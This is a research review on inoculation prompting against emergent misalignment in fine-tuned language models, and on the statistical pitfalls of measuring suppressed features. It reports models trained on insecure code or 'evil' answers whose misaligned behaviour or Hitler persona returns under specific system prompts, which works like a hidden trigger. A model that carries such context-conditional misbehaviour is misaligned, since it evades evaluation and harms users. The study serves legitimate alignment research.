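The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on three datasets that normally cause it, including insecure code. Misalignment fell substantially on all three, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one without that detail did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

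Inoculation also complicates the meaning of "out-of-distribution". If every fine-tuning example contains the instruction, ordinary prompts without it are out-of-distribution for fine-tuning, even though the model was trained on many such prompts earlier.

### The trait returns

Tan and colleagues noticed that some system prompts, such as "You write insecure code", brought misalignment back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts could too. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. This control matters because a prompt that openly asks for malice may produce it in any model.

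In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. They inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. Restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

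The range of prompts that restore a trait varies considerably. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt left the persona accessible only through very similar wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports comparable variation with an invented token in the training prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behavior, but the amount differed widely between training runs.

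Other ways of suppressing misalignment can leave the same gap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on helpful answers after the insecure code, rather than alongside it, worked better. A model trained only on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt.

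### How much comes from the change of prompt

Inoculation may work for two reasons. The instruction may account for the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Or the model may learn the trait but tie it to the training context, so the test doesn't trigger it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both in *Shifting the Gradient*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers.

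The meaning of the prompt mattered a great deal in this setup. Prompts that asked for evil behavior reduced its score from 91.7 to 31.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while random sentences left 97% of the behavior in place and neutral instructions left 95%. If the model needed only a marker for the training context, any fixed sentence should have protected it.

When the team changed the system prompt at test time, most of the evil behavior that had survived inoculation disappeared. It also fell in several models whose training had included irrelevant cues. Part of the measured protection therefore came from the mismatch between training and test prompts. A single fixed instruction also protected better than instructions drawn at random from a set of three. In a sycophancy test, the score after training was 5.6 with single prompts, 41.1 with the set and 94.1 without protection. This would be expected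 if a model can tie a trait to a fixed phrase more easily than to a varied one, although the three prompts may also have differed in how strongly they elicited the trait. Grant and colleagues found that the contribution of context depends on the prompts, the data and the training recipe, so no single percentage would apply generally.

### Prompts that produce similar internal states

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts restore a trait. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on five sets of harmful advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

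The team then tested 18 system prompts. For each, they recorded the model's state at the last token before its answer and calculated how similar it was to the average state on the inoculated training examples. They repeated the experiment with models that had learned to answer in capital letters, using 20 system prompts. The table gives rank correlations between this similarity and how often each prompt restored the trait.

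| Trait | Model size | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of prompt texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Internal states predicted behavior better than text similarity in every case, and the team used separate questions to measure similarity and behavior. The results for misaligned answers are more informative than those for capital letters. The capitalization prompts included "Do not write in uppercase", which is on the same subject as the inoculation prompt but has the opposite meaning, so text similarity was bound to predict poorly. The team also measured the internal states very near the output, where they may already reflect that the answer will begin with a capital letter, so their similarity could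 be detecting the behavior just before it appears rather than explaining it.

Kwon and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. They also compared whole states, which contain many features besides the one that carries the trait. Still, if a prompt returns the model to the state it was in during training, features that seemed to have disappeared could activate again.

### Lost on one set of prompts and intact on another

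An invented example shows how this could affect a measurement. It compares an inoculated model with one trained on the same data without inoculation, rather than with the original model, which never had the trait. A "cue" is anything in the prompt that resembles the inoculation prompt.

| Prompts | Training | Activation | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not inoculated | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
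| Ordinary | inoculated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| With cue | not inoculated | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| With cue | inoculated | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The feature has lost 88% of its importance on ordinary prompts, all through weaker activation, and none on prompts with the cue. If one prompt in ten contains the cue, the inoculated model's average attribution is 0.425 and the loss appears to be 79%. Because this overall loss depends on the mix of prompts, reporting results for the two kinds of prompt separately is more useful.

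The choice of prompts can also change why the feature appears to lose importance. If the later layers of both models respond to the feature only when its activation exceeds 1, the inoculated model's sensitivity to the feature is zero on ordinary prompts and normal on prompts with the cue.

None of these inoculation studies measured how strongly the later layers of the finished models respond to a trait feature. Grant and colleagues came closest by measuring activation along a trait direction, defined as the difference between the average activations on evil and non-evil answers. After training, activation along this direction had risen from its level in the original model by 5.7 in the unprotected model and by 2.2 in the inoculated one, which is evidence that activation is weaker after training with inoculation than without it.

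They also measured a gradient along the trait direction, but it was the gradient of the training loss. To see why this differs from sensitivity, suppose that the model is choosing between two tokens and that each unit of the feature raises the score of the correct one by s relative to the other. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then the size of the loss gradient is

(1 − p) × s

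If s stays at 0.5 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.05. An inoculation prompt can therefore shrink it just by making the training answer more likely, even if later layers use the feature as before.

Grant and colleagues reported the cosine between the direction in which training would push the state and the trait direction, which also ignores the gradient's length. Before training, the cosine was 0.0122 without inoculation and 0.0023 with it, so the prompt removed most of the push toward the trait. But the cosine also fell in the model trained without inoculation, from 0.0122 to −0.0041, as that model acquired the trait. A smaller value therefore doesn't mean that the feature has become unimportant. Removing this component of the gradient during inoculated training barely changed the result (1.1, compared with 1.2 when it was left in), so inoculation does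 not seem to depend on it.

Running the equal-dose test on both models, with and without the cue, would fill the gap.

### Inputs that the researcher creates

Ablation and steering can also put a network in a state it would never reach on its own. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made an early version of this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They studied text classifiers and methods that identify which words matter to a prediction, so a "feature" in their paper is usually a word rather than a direction.

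Researchers commonly judge such explanations by masking words. One score, called sufficiency, is

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence with only the chosen words

A low value means the chosen words are enough to support the prediction. Another score, comprehensiveness, measures how far confidence falls when the researcher removes the chosen words, so higher is better. Many methods also use masked texts to choose the words. The classifier may have seen no masked texts in training, so they would be unfamiliar both when the method chooses the words and when the researcher tests them.

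People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. Hase and colleagues were concerned that on inputs unlike the training data, a model's response may instead depend on its random starting weights and on training settings that nobody meant to explain. The usual objection to such inputs was that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused a drop in performance. Hase and colleagues thought this objection was too weak, because for a particular trained model it is clear that the prediction changed when the researcher replaced some words.

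One example is BERT, an early transformer, trained to classify the sentiment of single words. If a researcher masks the only word, every explanation compares the model's original prediction with its prediction for a mask token. The model never learned from its training data what to predict for that token.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of each training example with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The gain shows that the classifier is better at classifying masked texts, but it doesn't measure how much the random starting weights still affect its explanations. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the training removes this influence.

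Explanation scores also changed considerably. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues' best search method had a sufficiency of −1.65 points with ordinary training, meaning that the classifier was slightly more confident with most of the text hidden than with the full text visible. After Counterfactual Training, the score worsened to 14.16. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 72.78 to 47.80. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the masked texts are unfamiliar to the classifier. Because the explanation is judged by the same score the search optimizes, unfamiliar inputs can make it look better than it is.

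Other researchers had proposed solutions such as ROAR, which removes features from the training data and retrains the model, and EVAL-X, which trains a separate model to judge explanations. Hase and colleagues objected that ROAR can evaluate only large sets of explanations together, and that EVAL-X may not reflect how the original model works. Vafa and colleagues independently adopted a solution equivalent to one version of Counterfactual Training.

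Counterfactual Training produces a different model. This is acceptable for a developer who can train the classifier that way from the start. It is much less useful for finding out why a feature lost importance between two existing models, because the extra training could change the downstream response being studied. Keeping interventions close to naturally occurring states avoids this problem.

Steering often goes far outside that range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural change in activation between two inputs. In two selected settings, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% and 82% of the effect the team used as a reference. Steering by the natural amount had very little effect.

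The same dose can also be more unusual for one model than for another. Suppose a feature's activation ranges from 0 to 4 in the base model but only from 0 to 1 after fine-tuning. Raising it to 4 stays within the base model's normal range but goes well outside the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model could then respond less because the state is unfamiliar. Doses that keep the activation between 0 and 1 allow a fairer comparison, and results from larger doses are better reported separately.

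### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Prompts that provoke rare behavior are hard to collect, so researchers often use the same ones to choose features and to measure them, as Yang and colleagues did with toxic prompts. Reusing prompts this way biases the measurements even if the prompts are ordinary. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they pick a brain region for its strong response and then report that response from the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping". They applied widely used analyses to pure noise and found spurious effects.

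Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents and fine-tuning has not changed the average activation of any of them across all possible prompts. On a limited sample of prompts, the measured changes will still vary around zero. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 100 largest increases will average about 2.7. On fresh prompts, the average change for those same 100 latents will be close to zero.

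The noise here comes from the choice of prompts. Running both models again on the same prompts would reproduce the same activations, so it would not reveal the error. The changes are real for those prompts, but treating them as typical of other prompts is misleading.

Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues selected the top 1,000 of 2.1 million latents. Under the same assumptions, the measured changes in these latents would average about 3.6 standard deviations even if none had truly changed. They used the shortlist only to choose which latents to steer, so inflated changes mattered less than they would in an estimate of why a feature lost importance.

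Selection also distorts the split between activation and sensitivity. Suppose every latent has a true activation of 4 in both models, while its sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The researcher chooses the 100 latents whose measured activation fell most. For simplicity, assume only the fine-tuned model's activations are measured with noise. The last two columns use the midpoint split.

| Prompts for the estimate | Activation, before and after | Sensitivity, before and after | Activation part | Sensitivity part |
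|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts as for selection | 4 → 1.33 | 0.5 → 0.4 | −1.20 | −0.27 |
| Fresh prompts | 4 → 4 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0 | −0.40 |

Weaker activation seems to explain 82% of the fall on the original prompts but explains none of it on fresh prompts. Choosing latents by their change in sensitivity would create the opposite bias, toward weaker downstream use. Choosing them by their change in attribution could inflate the apparent contribution of either one, depending on which measurement is noisier.

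The bias can also affect comparisons that the researcher did not use for selection. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation in which a region responds equally to conditions A and B. If the researcher locates the region by comparing A with D, then compares A with B in the same data, A and B appear to differ significantly. The selection favors places where noise raised the response to A, and that noise affects every comparison that includes A.

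A researcher can easily create an apparent loss of importance by picking features for their high attribution in the base model, since some of the high scores may be due to chance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the reverse effect when researchers group neurons by their activity before a manipulation. The neurons with low activity then seem to become more active because some of the low readings were due to chance. If half of the variation in measured attribution is noise, features that score 2 points above average will score only about 1 point above average on a second set of prompts, even in the same model. Someone who used the second set for the fine-tuned model would see a fall that training did not cause. Running both models on the same prompts helps because an unusual sample then affects both measurements.

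### Splitting the prompts by family

Holding out some prompts for testing, as Guo and colleagues did, removes most of this bias if the held-out prompts are independent of those used to choose the features. A random split may not make them independent, because researchers often write many versions of the same jailbreak or scenario, and some versions may end up in each group.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, discusses the related error of treating connected measurements as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%. A standard formula shows how much it matters. With n prompts in families of m, and a correlation r between measurements in the same family, the effective number of prompts is

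n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 1,000 prompts consist of 20 scenarios with 50 versions each, and the correlation r between results from versions of the same scenario is 0.5, the prompts provide about as much information as 39 independent prompts.

When unfamiliar prompts are the subject of the study, the researcher can't replace them with ordinary text. The following procedure keeps them and avoids testing features on the prompts that selected them:

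1. Group the prompts into families that share a scenario, template or cue. Assign whole families at random to a selection set or an evaluation set, and keep ordinary prompts as a separate category in both.
2. Before examining the results, fix the layer, the output score, the activation baseline and the number of latents to choose. Also fix the order in which activation and sensitivity change, or commit to reporting both orders and the midpoint.
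3. Choose the latents on the selection set only.
4. Run both models on the same texts from the evaluation set and split the change in attribution on each text. Average the parts within each family and then across families, so that a family with many versions doesn't dominate.
5. Repeat step 4 with random latents that are active about as often and as strongly in the base model, measured on the selection set. Their average change shows how much general drift to expect.
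6. Calculate a confidence interval for each part by repeatedly resampling whole families. Do the same for the difference between the chosen and the random latents.

Suppose the activation part for the chosen latents is −1.2 on the selection set but −0.7 on the evaluation set, with an interval from −1.0 to −0.4. If the same part is −0.1 for random latents, weaker activation probably contributed to the loss, but by less than the selection set suggested. If the sensitivity part is −0.3 with an interval from −0.7 to +0.1, we can't tell whether the later layers also respond less. Narrowing that interval would require more prompt families, because more versions of the same prompts would barely help.

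Results from one family of cues, such as coding cues, may also not hold for another, such as role-playing cues. In the inoculation experiments, harmless or opposite instructions could restore a trait as well. A study of a suppressed feature should therefore include several families and report the two parts for each. To test whether the result extends to an unfamiliar family, the researcher can leave one family out of the selection set and use it only for evaluation.
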